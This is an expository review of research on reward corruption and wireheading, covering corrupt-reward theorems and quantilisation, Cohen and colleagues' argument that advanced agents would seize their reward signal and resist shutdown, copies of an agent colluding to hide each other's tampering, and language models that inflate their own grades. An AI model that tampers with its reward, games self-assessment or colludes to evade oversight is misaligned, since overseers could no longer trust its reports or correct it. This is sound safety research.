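$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t)=\max_{\pi'}\dot G_t(\mu,\pi')-\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$$

Here $\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$ is the expected total true reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ up to time $t$. The worst-case regret is the largest value of this difference over all the environments the agent might be in. Dividing it by the number of steps gives a value between 0 and 1.

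### The no-free-lunch theorem

If the designers cannot rule out any reward function or any corruption function, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. An example with two states shows why. The robot can move freely between the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, and the kitchen, where it observes 0, and it spends a share $p$ of its time in the shower.

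| World | True reward in the shower | True reward in the kitchen | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 1 | 0 | $1-p$ |
| Both rewards corrupted | 0 | 1 | $p$ |

The robot observes the same things in both worlds, so it acts the same way and $p$ is the same in both. Either $p$ or $1-p$ is at least one half, so every policy has a worst-case regret of at least one half. The worst policy has a regret of 1, twice this lower bound.

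The proof applies this construction to any environment by defining a mirror world with true reward $\dot R^-(s)=1-\dot R(s)$ and corruption function $C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x)$. The two changes cancel, so the observed rewards are identical, but a policy that gets high true reward in one world gets low true reward in the other.

With more states, the problem is worse than the theorem shows. If ten freely accessible states all show a reward of 0, but one is really worth 1, every policy spends at most a tenth of its time in at least one state. If that state is the one worth 1, the policy's regret is at least 0.9. An agent that wanders at random can also achieve a regret of 0.9, which fits the paper's conclusion that no agent can outperform a random one without some assumption about the corruption.

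Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, since unlimited corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. But it means that a more intelligent agent would not solve the problem, and that the designers have to know something about where corruption can occur.

### Treating reward as evidence is not enough

Everitt and colleagues therefore added two assumptions. The first is that corruption is limited. The designers know that certain states are safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the lab, and at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The second is that the environment is easy. The agent can reach any state from any other and stay there, and high true rewards are common. For any threshold $\delta$, at most a share $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below it, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

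They compared two Bayesian agents under these assumptions. The reward agent maximises observed reward. The corrupt-reward (CR) agent maximises true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence of it, which resembles the idea behind VRL. Even so, they proved that in some environments satisfying both assumptions, both agents have a long-run worst-case regret of $1-1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of risky states.

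Take three risky rooms, of which up to two may be corrupt.

| Room | Observed reward | True reward in world 1 | True reward in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Garden | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

A CR agent that considers corruption unlikely settles in the shower. In world 2, it loses 2/3 per step for the rest of its life, and no further observation can correct its choice. An agent with different beliefs might prefer the kitchen, but would then lose 2/3 per step in world 1. Whichever room the agent prefers after exploring is the worst room in some permitted world.

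This result covers the worst case. If corruption is rare and falls on states at random, the CR agent will usually do well. But an agent that searches for the highest observed reward is more likely to end up in a corrupt state than chance would suggest, because a short-circuited sensor produces high observed reward.

### Learning about a state from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it gets no evidence against the reward of 1 it observes in the shower. The first remedy that Everitt and colleagues propose is decoupled feedback, where an agent in state $s$ receives information about the reward of some state $s'$, which may differ from $s$. For instance, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person there how good it is to stand in the shower.

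If the corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is learning about, the agent can determine a state's true reward by observing it from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, at most $q$ reports are false, so the true reports, which all agree, form a majority.

Suppose at most one room is corrupt. The robot observes in the shower that showering is worth 1, and in the kitchen that it is worth 0. One of these observations is false, but the robot cannot tell which. If it also observes in the garden that showering is worth 0, the kitchen and garden cannot both be wrong, so the robot knows that showering is worth 0 and that the shower is the corrupt room.

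Under these conditions, the average regret of the CR agent falls to zero. The same agent could lose 2/3 per step forever in the three rooms above because it lacked data there. The proof gives an upper bound of $4D|A|^{2D}|S|^3$ on the expected time a randomly wandering agent needs to learn, where $D$ is the longest travel time between two states and $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states. For a 5 by 5 grid with five actions, this is about $8\times10^{16}$ steps, though a real agent would need far fewer.

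How far the remedy helps depends on the kind of feedback. Everitt and colleagues considered four:

| Source of feedback | What the agent can learn from where it is | Can it overcome a corrupted sensor? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | The reward of the present state | Only if no state is corrupt |
| A person's actions | The relative value of states within easy reach | Not reliably |
| Stories about what people value | The value of any state a story can describe | Yes, if it can hear stories in enough places |
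| Careful human evaluations | The value of any state, learned in the lab | Yes |

The second row settles a disagreement among researchers about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts alongside the person whose goals it is inferring. Some had argued that such an agent has no interest in corrupting its evidence and is therefore not vulnerable. Everitt and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two states. In state 2, the agent always sees the person trying to stay there. Either the person prefers state 2 and succeeds in staying half the time, or the agent's senses are wrong and the person is trying to leave, which also works half the time. Both explanations predict the same observations, so an agent that considers corruption less likely concludes that the person likes state 2. It then stays there forever, which is the worst outcome if the person wanted to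 leave. Everitt and colleagues add that this takes a more elaborate setup than fooling an ordinary reward agent, so cooperative agents may be less vulnerable.

Decoupled feedback works best against errors from faulty sensors. If people consistently overrate a state, the agent will get the same wrong rating from every source, so the majority will be wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that handling such errors requires different assumptions.

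### Choosing at random among good states

Their second remedy needs no extra data. The CR agent fails because it picks the one state that looks best, which may be the corrupt one. A quantilising agent instead chooses at random among all the states that look good enough. The idea comes from Jessica Taylor, whose work on "quantilizers" was announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The announcement gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. An agent that optimises less hard is less likely to choose such an extreme plan.

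In the simplest version, the agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, goes there and stays. Raising $\delta$ raises the minimum true reward of the uncorrupted candidates but leaves fewer of them, so corrupt states can make up a larger share.

Everitt and colleagues bound the regret as follows. Of the candidates, at most $q$ are corrupt, and in the worst case these are worth 0. The others are worth at least $\delta$. In an easy environment, the proof takes the number of candidates to be at least $(1-\delta)|S|$, so the regret per step is at most

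$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right)$$

The bound is lowest at $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, where it becomes

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

| Share of corrupt states, $q/\lvert S\rvert$ | Best threshold $\delta$ | Maximum regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With 25 states and one corrupt state, for example, the threshold is 0.8. The proof's worst case has five candidates, four worth 0.8 and one worth 0, so the expected reward is 0.64 and the regret is 0.36.

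Random behaviour is not enough by itself. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, one of which leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1, while the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that occasionally acts at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, whether it is following its estimates or acting at random. The quantilising agent picks at random between the two states instead of the 100 actions, so it has an even chance of choosing the honest one.

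The same problem arises for an agent that cannot stay in one state and has to choose a whole policy. If many routes lead to a single corrupt state, a random choice among high-reward policies will usually pick one that follows one of those routes. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general version that chooses among policies whose rewards come from different states. They regard it as a theoretical construction because it would have to evaluate every policy. Its guarantee is also weak when an agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards.

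The quantilising agent also needs a threshold low enough to include honest behaviour. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a threshold about a fifth below the highest observed reward would admit many winning policies. In Aslanides's maze, the blue tile gives so much reward that the threshold would have to be about a hundred-trillionth of the highest observed reward for the agent to consider the dispenser.

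### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the second remedy in a gridworld of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, empty tiles gave 0.1, and walking into a wall gave 0. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and it knew its position. Each agent was run 100 times, for a million steps each time.

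None of the agents was an approximation of AIXI. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each state and updates it from the rewards it receives. In this experiment, it took a random action 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. Softmax Q-learning is more likely to choose actions with higher estimates. The table gives the average reward per step.

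| Agent | One goal: observed | One goal: true | Two goals: observed | Two goals: true | Four goals: observed | Four goals: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.671 | 0.074 | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.943 | 0.133 | 0.931 | 0.621 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
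| Quantilising, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.944 | 0.504 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agent observed about as much reward as Q-learning but earned more than 70 times as much true reward.

Aslanides also lists SARSA among the program's agents. Unlike Q-learning, SARSA updates its estimates with the action it actually takes next, not the one with the highest estimated value. Everitt and colleagues published no figures for it, but it learns from the same observed reward, so it would probably go to the corrupt tile as well.

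Q-learning had no model of the corrupt tile. It found the tile by trial and error and treated it as the best one on the grid. The experiment shows that an ordinary learner will settle on a false reward it comes across, but not that it will work out how to create one.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the quantilising agent's results. All three thresholds lie between the rewards of an empty tile and a goal tile, so the agent always chooses among the goal tiles and the corrupt one. With four goals, it should choose a goal four times in five, for an average true reward of 0.72. With two it should earn 0.60, and with one 0.45. The results for two and four goals are close to these figures, but they vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45, because each run ends on either a goal tile or the corrupt one. With four goals, about one run in five should therefore end in permanent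 wireheading.

For one goal, the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 gave unexpectedly low true rewards of 0.133 and 0.049, far below 0.45, and the paper does not explain why. The program may not have followed the definition, for instance by settling on a tile before it had found the goal.

The grid also violates the regret bound's assumption that high rewards are common. Even with four goals, 20 of the 25 tiles are worth only 0.1, so the bound of 0.36 does not apply. With one goal, an agent that followed the definition exactly would have a regret of 0.45. The remedy did well on the grids with more goals because good tiles outnumbered corrupt ones.

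### What the designers have to know

VRL and decoupled feedback can both use states the designers know are uncorrupted, but such states are not enough by themselves. In the three-room example, adding a safe lab would not help an ordinary reward learner, because the reward in the lab gives no information about the shower.

Everitt and Hutter avoided this problem by using a short list of candidate utility functions, which linked the rewards in honest states to those everywhere else. Decoupled feedback allows any true reward function but requires the safe state to provide information about the other states. Quantilisation requires only a limit on the number of corrupt states and good reason to think that there are many more honest high-reward states than corrupt ones, so the designers don't have to identify any safe state.

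The two papers also prove different things. The VRL theorem concerns the agent's incentives, while regret measures what the agent achieves. Suppose a robot steps into the shower to clean it, receives a reward of 1 and concludes that being in the shower is good. The robot is not trying to deceive itself, yet it has high regret. VRL would stop the robot only if the robot already predicted that the shower would distort its reward. Everitt and colleagues note that their results are irrelevant when the relation between observed and true reward is known exactly, since the designers could then write down the true reward.

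The 2017 model leaves out the kind of tampering that Ring and Orseau studied. In the model, the agent always knows its true state, and the corruption ends when it leaves the corrupt state. But a delusion box can hide the state, and a single visit to the blue tile in AIXIjs changes every later reward. A quantilising agent, which visits every state before it chooses, would step on the blue tile while exploring and then find that all tiles looked equally good.

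Designers could describe such a world by counting each tile twice, once with an accurate reward signal and once with an altered one. But half of all states would then be corrupt, and the agent could not return from the altered half, which violates the assumption that it can reach any state from any other. Everitt and colleagues list as open questions both hidden states and corruption that the agent can influence, for example by building a delusion box around itself.

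## Whether the result holds outside the toy settings (2020 to 2026)

The toy settings deliberately include an opportunity to tamper with the reward, and most of the simulations also give the agent a model that includes it. Designers of a real machine would try to avoid both, so a real agent would have to discover for itself that it can take control of its reward. It would also have to reason about its own sensors and pursue reward in the first place. Researchers dispute all three conditions, and the evidence ranges from informal arguments to theorems and an experiment with trained language models.

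Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether sufficiently capable agents will always find ways to shortcut their reward signal. They studied when tampering becomes an instrumental goal, meaning a way for the agent to achieve its other goals. Like Majha and colleagues, they used causal diagrams. The person drawing such a diagram decides what the agent can affect, so the diagram doesn't show whether the agent would discover this itself.

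### The number on the box and the number the camera sees

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would find out that it could interfere with how it gets its reward. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly reports how good the world is, so nobody has to judge this. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

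In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said he had seen no convincing way to turn an instruction to make the world better into a program for choosing actions, though he did not think it impossible. Until someone finds one, a physical process has to turn what the designers care about into a signal.

The agent has to work out where its reward comes from, and Cohen and his colleagues consider two hypotheses. Under the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and under the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. The agent could also consider other hypotheses, such as that the reward equals the number sent down a wire after the program has read the image. All of these fit the agent's experience equally well as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

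The agent can separate the two models by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.

| Situation | Reward under the distal model | Reward under the proximal model |
|---|---|---|
| Box shows 0.6, nothing in between | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Box shows 0.6, paper shows 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The agent receives 1, so it discards the distal model and from then on tries to maximise the number the camera records. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter stress that the operators need not have made any mistake in handing out rewards.

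The agent could not have obtained this evidence through honest work, because the two models make different predictions only after somebody interferes with the signal. The operators can't settle the question in their favour either, because if they put the paper there themselves, the agent still receives the number on the paper and draws the same conclusion.

### When the test is worth making

An agent that plans rationally makes the test only if it expects to gain from it. Suppose the agent has $m$ steps left, earns an average reward of $r$ per step by honest work, and gives the proximal model a probability of $p$. Suppose also that the test costs it a total reward of $c$, and that it could hold its reward at 1 for the remaining steps if the proximal model is true. The test is then worthwhile if

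$$p\,m\,(1-r)>c$$

In the interview, Cohen gave the example of an agent that cares only about its next five rewards and thinks one model a billion times more likely than the other. It should not bother to test, because with $r=0.5$ its expected gain would be about 2.5 billionths of a point.

The result changes quickly with the horizon. The table uses $r=0.5$ and $c=1$. Its last column is for an agent that weights models by length, as AIXI does. The column shows how many bits longer than the distal model the proximal model would have to be to prevent the test.

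| Steps left | Probability needed | Extra length that prevents the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 1 bit |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 9 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 19 bits |

Nineteen bits is less than three letters of ordinary text. Whether the proximal model needs more extra bits than that depends on what the agent has to know anyway. A chess program that has only encountered chess positions can explain its rewards very briefly, by saying that it gets them for winning. The proximal model would have to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and the part of the computer that records the result. Cohen therefore expects such a program to spend no time on the proximal model.

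An agent that manages an office already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, so basing the reward on the camera's number instead of the box's number adds little to the model. The argument is strongest for agents that do many kinds of work in the real world over long periods, and weakest for narrow game-playing agents.

### The six assumptions

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne set out their assumptions explicitly, so a critic can say which one to reject.

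| | Assumption | A case where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | It does one narrow task that it learned in advance |
| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Its designers make it avoid uncertain outcomes |
| 3 | It does not start with a very large bias towards the distal model | It knows only chess |
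| 4 | Testing the models costs little | It cares only about the next few rewards |
| 5 | With enough possible actions, it can probably gain lasting control of its reward | Its designers confine it physically |
| 6 | It is likely to beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | Its opponents are nearly as capable |

Under the first four assumptions, the agent tests where its reward comes from and adopts the proximal model. The other two lead to the much stronger claim that the agent would take control of the world to protect its reward.

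Ring and Orseau assumed, in a footnote, that the agent's belief in a delusion box was high enough. The argument fills that gap by giving reasons why an agent with no special knowledge of a box would investigate, but it is informal. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors show that an ideal agent can be so certain of disaster that it never experiments, and the 2022 paper rules out such agents by assumption. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the assumption about planning, but he thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would produce agents that satisfy it unless somebody makes a special effort to avoid them.

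One objection is that designers could train the agent not to count tampered rewards. An interviewer suggested putting paper in front of the camera several times during training and telling the agent that these examples were invalid. Cohen replied that the agent would receive that message through another physical signal, such as a button that operators press to cancel a reward. The proximal model could then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". Each such exception makes the model longer, so enough of them might lead the agent to dismiss it. Cohen thought this worth investigating. The calculation above gives a rough target, because every extra bit doubles the planning horizon needed to make the test worthwhile.

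Another objection is that an agent clever enough to secure a camera could more easily change the number in its own memory. Cohen answered that people would notice the change and switch the agent off. The agent would therefore also have to protect the altered memory, much as Ring and Orseau's mortal reward agent protects its code.

This need for protection makes the agent dangerous. *The Conversation* lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that could damage the camera. The agent could always use more energy to guard against them, so it would compete with people for all the energy on Earth. In the interview, Cohen imagined an agent reducing the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. The improvement is tiny, but an agent that maximises only reward has no better use for the energy.

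An agent with a short horizon has much less reason to do this. With AIXIjs's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of an immediate one, so the agent gains almost nothing from long-term security. Cohen accepts that the argument does not apply to sufficiently short-sighted agents. *Michael Cohen*, his profile on the website of the non-profit research organisation LawZero, describes his research as mostly a search for agents that violate the argument's assumptions, with some success.

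The argument makes few predictions about present systems. Cohen doubts that it applies to moderately capable agents, because an agent that tampers visibly and fails to secure its position loses future reward when people shut it down. The agents in the AIXIjs maze did not face this risk, since nobody could switch them off. If Cohen is right, a real agent that planned well could recognise the opportunity to tamper and still behave honestly for years. Good behaviour would then be weak evidence of safety, and the argument would be difficult to test before agents could tamper successfully.

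### What an agent outside the world can know about its sensors

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons from outside the game. AIXI's definition is dualistic in the same way, since it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. This raises the question of whether such an agent could reason about tampering with itself.

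AIXI could model tampering with cameras and reward wires. One of its candidate environments can simulate the magic box, the camera and the paper, and output a reward of 1 after the agent covers the lens. The agent only needs to predict which number follows which action, and doesn't need to know that the camera is its own.

AIXI can predict that an action will be followed by rewards of 0 forever, but it assumes that it would still be choosing its actions throughout. It therefore can't represent a world in which someone has replaced its program with a simpleton. This dualism doesn't prevent AIXI from seizing a reward signal, but it is an obstacle to the protective behaviour that Ring and Orseau, and also Cohen, describe.

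### An agent that predicts its own actions

The most direct repair is to let the agent treat its own actions as part of what it has to explain. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Where ordinary AIXI weights candidates only by their predictions of observations and rewards, joint AIXI weights them by how well they predicted the whole history, actions included:

$$w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}$$

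Here $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability that candidate $i$ gives to the history $h$ followed by the action $a$, and $w_i$ is its initial weight. The weights change even when the agent is only considering an action. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as evidence about the world, including parts the choice doesn't affect.

This could change an agent's decision about tampering. Suppose the agent considers two worlds equally likely, one where careful engineers built both it and its sensors, and one where careless engineers did.

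| World | Chance that the agent tampers | Reward for tampering | Reward for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Careless | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 |

Ordinary AIXI gives each world a probability of 0.5 whichever action it considers. It expects a reward of 0.5 from tampering and 0.6 from honest work, so it works honestly. Joint AIXI treats its own tampering as evidence that it is in the careless world. When it considers tampering, it gives that world a probability of 0.9, so it expects a reward of 0.9 and tampers. If agents usually tampered in the careful world instead, the same reasoning would discourage tampering. Predicting its own actions therefore doesn't by itself make an agent more or less likely to wirehead.

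Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. In effect, this agent writes its own reward, though Wyeth and Hutter do not discuss sensors or wireheading. For some infinite sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards falls towards zero, although a person would spot the rule immediately. Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem, because the rule is one of its candidate environments and keeps at least its initial weight.

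The failure would not stop joint AIXI from wireheading in this environment. The sequence of actions that defeats it has to be uncomputable, so no program can produce it. An agent that sets its reward to 1 at every step produces an endless string of ones, which a very short program can print, so the agent soon predicts it with near certainty.

Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial repair. The original model's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one, so they divide each by the total. If there are only two possible symbols, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, these become 0.75 and 0.25. They prove that this normalised version learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the interaction never ends. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance.

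Wyeth and Hutter's negative result assumes the worst about the agent's actions, as if an adversary had chosen them, because no candidate program can reproduce how the agent really chooses. The real joint AIXI may never take the actions that defeat it. The positive result covers only predictions about actions the agent does take, so an agent that never covers the camera may not learn what would happen if it did. Ordinary AIXI has the same problem with actions it doesn't explore.

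### Other agents inside their own world

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an approach developed at MIRI that uses reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. If AIXI has access to one, its candidate worlds can contain AIXI itself. An algorithm can approach a suitable oracle by running for longer, so this agent is in one respect easier to approximate than the original. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

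In 2012, Orseau and Ring took a more radical approach, describing an agent as only a collection of bits inside the program that computes the world. The environment could alter such an agent as easily as it alters a rock. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little about the agent.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine reflective oracles with agents that predict their own actions to study how agents predict and cooperate with one another. Two identical agents may each have a selfish reason to betray the other, but an agent that expects its copy to choose as it does will cooperate, because it compares mutual cooperation with mutual betrayal.

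This raises a concern about using AI systems to guard one another's reward signals. Suppose two copies can each tamper and report the other. They get the following rewards.

| | Copy stays quiet | Copy reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays quiet | 0.9 | 0 |
| Agent reports | 1 | 0.4 |

An agent reports if it treats its copy's choice as independent of its own, because reporting gives it a higher reward whatever the copy does. If it expects its copy to make the same choice, it compares 0.9 for both staying quiet with 0.4 for both reporting, and stays quiet. The agent and its copy then both keep their tampered rewards.

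Cohen reached a similar conclusion without assuming identical agents. In the interview, he argued that an agent supervising a more capable one would accept maximum reward in exchange for not interfering. When his interviewer suggested giving two agents opposite goals, he compared it to expecting two basketball shooters to block each other's shots perfectly forever. If either gained any advantage, the balance would collapse. These replies assume that the supervising agents maximise reward, which is disputed.

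### Whether trained agents pursue reward at all

AIXI pursues reward by definition, but most modern systems are neural networks whose behaviour comes from training. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that such networks will probably not make reward their main goal, however much reward their training involves.

By a "reward optimizer", Turner means an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A later note limits the post to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly instead of planning with a model of the world. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the network's weights $\theta$ after each action by

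$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ is the reward that followed. The baseline $b$ is usually a running average of past rewards, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The action becomes more likely if the reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

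The reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier, so the network does not need to receive it as an input or predict it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", since the reward serves to strengthen whatever behaviour came before it.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the habits of noticing rubbish, picking it up and carrying it. If the robot has never pressed the button, no reward has strengthened button-pressing. A robot that pressed it in one episode in a million would have only about a 1% chance of pressing it at least once in 10,000 episodes.

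A more capable robot might learn what the button does. Turner expects it to leave the button alone, because pressing it would strengthen its tendency to press the button and weaken its concern for rubbish, which would be bad by its present standards. Hibbard reasoned similarly about methamphetamine, but he had designed an agent with a utility function over the world. Turner argues that ordinary training may produce something similar without anyone writing a utility function.

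Turner argues that training selects equally for agents that seek reward and agents that seek anything that always accompanies it. This is his answer to the usual objection that training selects for agents that get high reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a red object, training favours agents that seek reward, red objects or the object's location. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce animals whose main aim is to do so.

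Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, which is a stronger claim than the theory supports, since AIXI with a dogmatic prior may never tamper. But he knows of no training method that produces something like AIXI in the limit. He also explains that proofs that an algorithm finds the best policy offer little guidance, because they generally require the agent to try everything, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself.

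This distinction fits the earlier simulations. The agents in the blue-tile maze planned for reward explicitly, so Turner's objection doesn't apply to them. The Q-learning agent that settled on a corrupt tile in 2017 did not, but its grid had 25 tiles and it took about 100,000 random actions in a million steps. It was bound to find the corrupt tile, and Turner expects this not to hold in a larger world.

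### Replies to Turner

Cohen's main reply concerns agents that have to learn what counts as success while they work. To do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, played 50 times each, for example, an agent has to use its first few attempts at each game to find out what raises the score and then do more of it. It therefore has to treat some observation as evidence about its goal. Cohen argues that this is the same as trying to maximise reward, whatever people call it. He also finds it implausible that a system could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to.

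Cohen agrees that a narrowly trained system might pursue only its task. Turner would say that a chess program wants to win, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning. Cohen considers these descriptions equivalent but prefers his own because it makes clear how strongly the program must be biased towards the task. On this view, they disagree about whether a general agent would have that bias.

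The video game example is not enough to prove Cohen's argument. An agent can use the score to learn what the game is about without wanting a forged score, just as most human players watch the score without wanting to falsify it. His argument is stronger for an agent that has learned, over thousands of games, to keep investigating what its score depends on, because it may also investigate the machine that calculates the score.

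Human behaviour is also weaker evidence for Turner's argument than it seems. He suggests that people usually avoid wireheading because they have learned to care about other things through a process like reinforcement learning. But people are also born with drives such as hunger, so their resistance may be partly innate. A network that starts with random weights has no such drives. A pretrained language model has already been trained on a great deal of human text, and Turner had not yet analysed the effect of that training.

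Turner also concedes that the choice of algorithm might matter, and that training on a very wide range of tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is what all the tasks have in common. He adds that some people value their own reward, so some trained agents might too. His post therefore casts doubt on wireheading as the default outcome but doesn't rule it out.

An agent that doesn't value reward might also seize the button. A footnote in the post credits Quintin Pope with the point that such an agent would probably want control of the button to stop other people from changing its values. From outside, it could look identical to a reward maximiser until they had control, when the reward maximiser would press the button and the other agent would go back to collecting rubbish.

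### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested what training does when a language model controls its own reward. The model produces an answer $y$, then grades it with a number $g$ between 0 and 1. This resembles the two-part action in Ring and Orseau's setting, with the grade replacing the delusion box program.

They first prove that the best policy is to tamper at every step if tampering is possible in every state and always produces the maximum reward of 1, while no honest action has an expected reward above $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. Tampering at the present step then gains at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$, or 0.8 if honest work earns at most 0.2. An agent that acts honestly now can't make up the difference later, because tampering already leads to the maximum reward forever. The result matches Ring and Orseau's proof for the informed reward agent. It doesn't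 show whether a trained network will find this policy, which is the point Turner disputes.

The experiment used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What it receives as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score, whatever grade it gives |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade |

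The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting trained them with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on 100 examples. The prompts were identical in the Honest and Selfgrade conditions, so any difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, grade inflation was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 with self-grading, and close to zero or negative when grades were not linked to reward.

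Controlling the reward increased the inflation but was not its only cause. On summaries, the models overrated themselves by 0.55 even when their grades had no effect, so the link to reward accounts for the remaining 0.37. Part of the 0.55 may come from how Africa and Ting scored the summaries. They used ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score badly. A model that graded such a summary highly would appear overconfident.

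The differences between tasks are also hard to interpret. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation because honest work has a less certain payoff. But a grade cannot exceed 1, so inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model with an accuracy of 0.05 can inflate its grades by up to 0.95, while one with an accuracy of 0.75 can inflate them by only 0.25. Summaries may show more inflation mainly because the models were worse at them.

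### Training pressure or intent

Under REINFORCE, grades can inflate without any plan to cheat. Suppose the average reward so far is 0.6. If the model happens to give itself 0.9, the difference is +0.3, and training makes that grade more likely. A grade of 0.4 gives a difference of −0.2 and becomes less likely. Over many rounds the grades drift upwards. Once nearly every grade is 0.95, the average is also 0.95, the difference is close to zero, and learning almost stops.

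The same calculation explains why the summaries got worse. Training adjusts the answer and the grade together, using only the grade. An excellent summary and a useless one receive the same adjustment if the model gives them the same grade, so training does not steer the model towards better summaries.

The experiment is compatible with Turner's argument because his prediction was about agents that have to go out of their way to reach the reward button. The model had to print a grade in every round, which was equivalent to pressing the button, and the reward strengthened whatever grade it gave. Turner had recommended keeping the button away from an agent early in training for this reason.

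The results don't show that the models preferred reward to their task either. A model can answer well and then give itself a high grade, so it never has to choose between the task and the reward, which is the choice that defines Turner's reward optimizer. Mistral, for example, kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

A further test could show whether a model gives high grades out of habit or to get reward. After training, researchers could tell the model that its reward is now 1 minus the grade it gives, then observe its next grades without further training. A model that understood and pursued its reward would switch to low grades, while one acting out of habit would keep giving high ones. This test would also detect the kind of general knowledge about reward that Cohen's argument requires, because the model would have to apply that knowledge to a rule that training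 had never rewarded.

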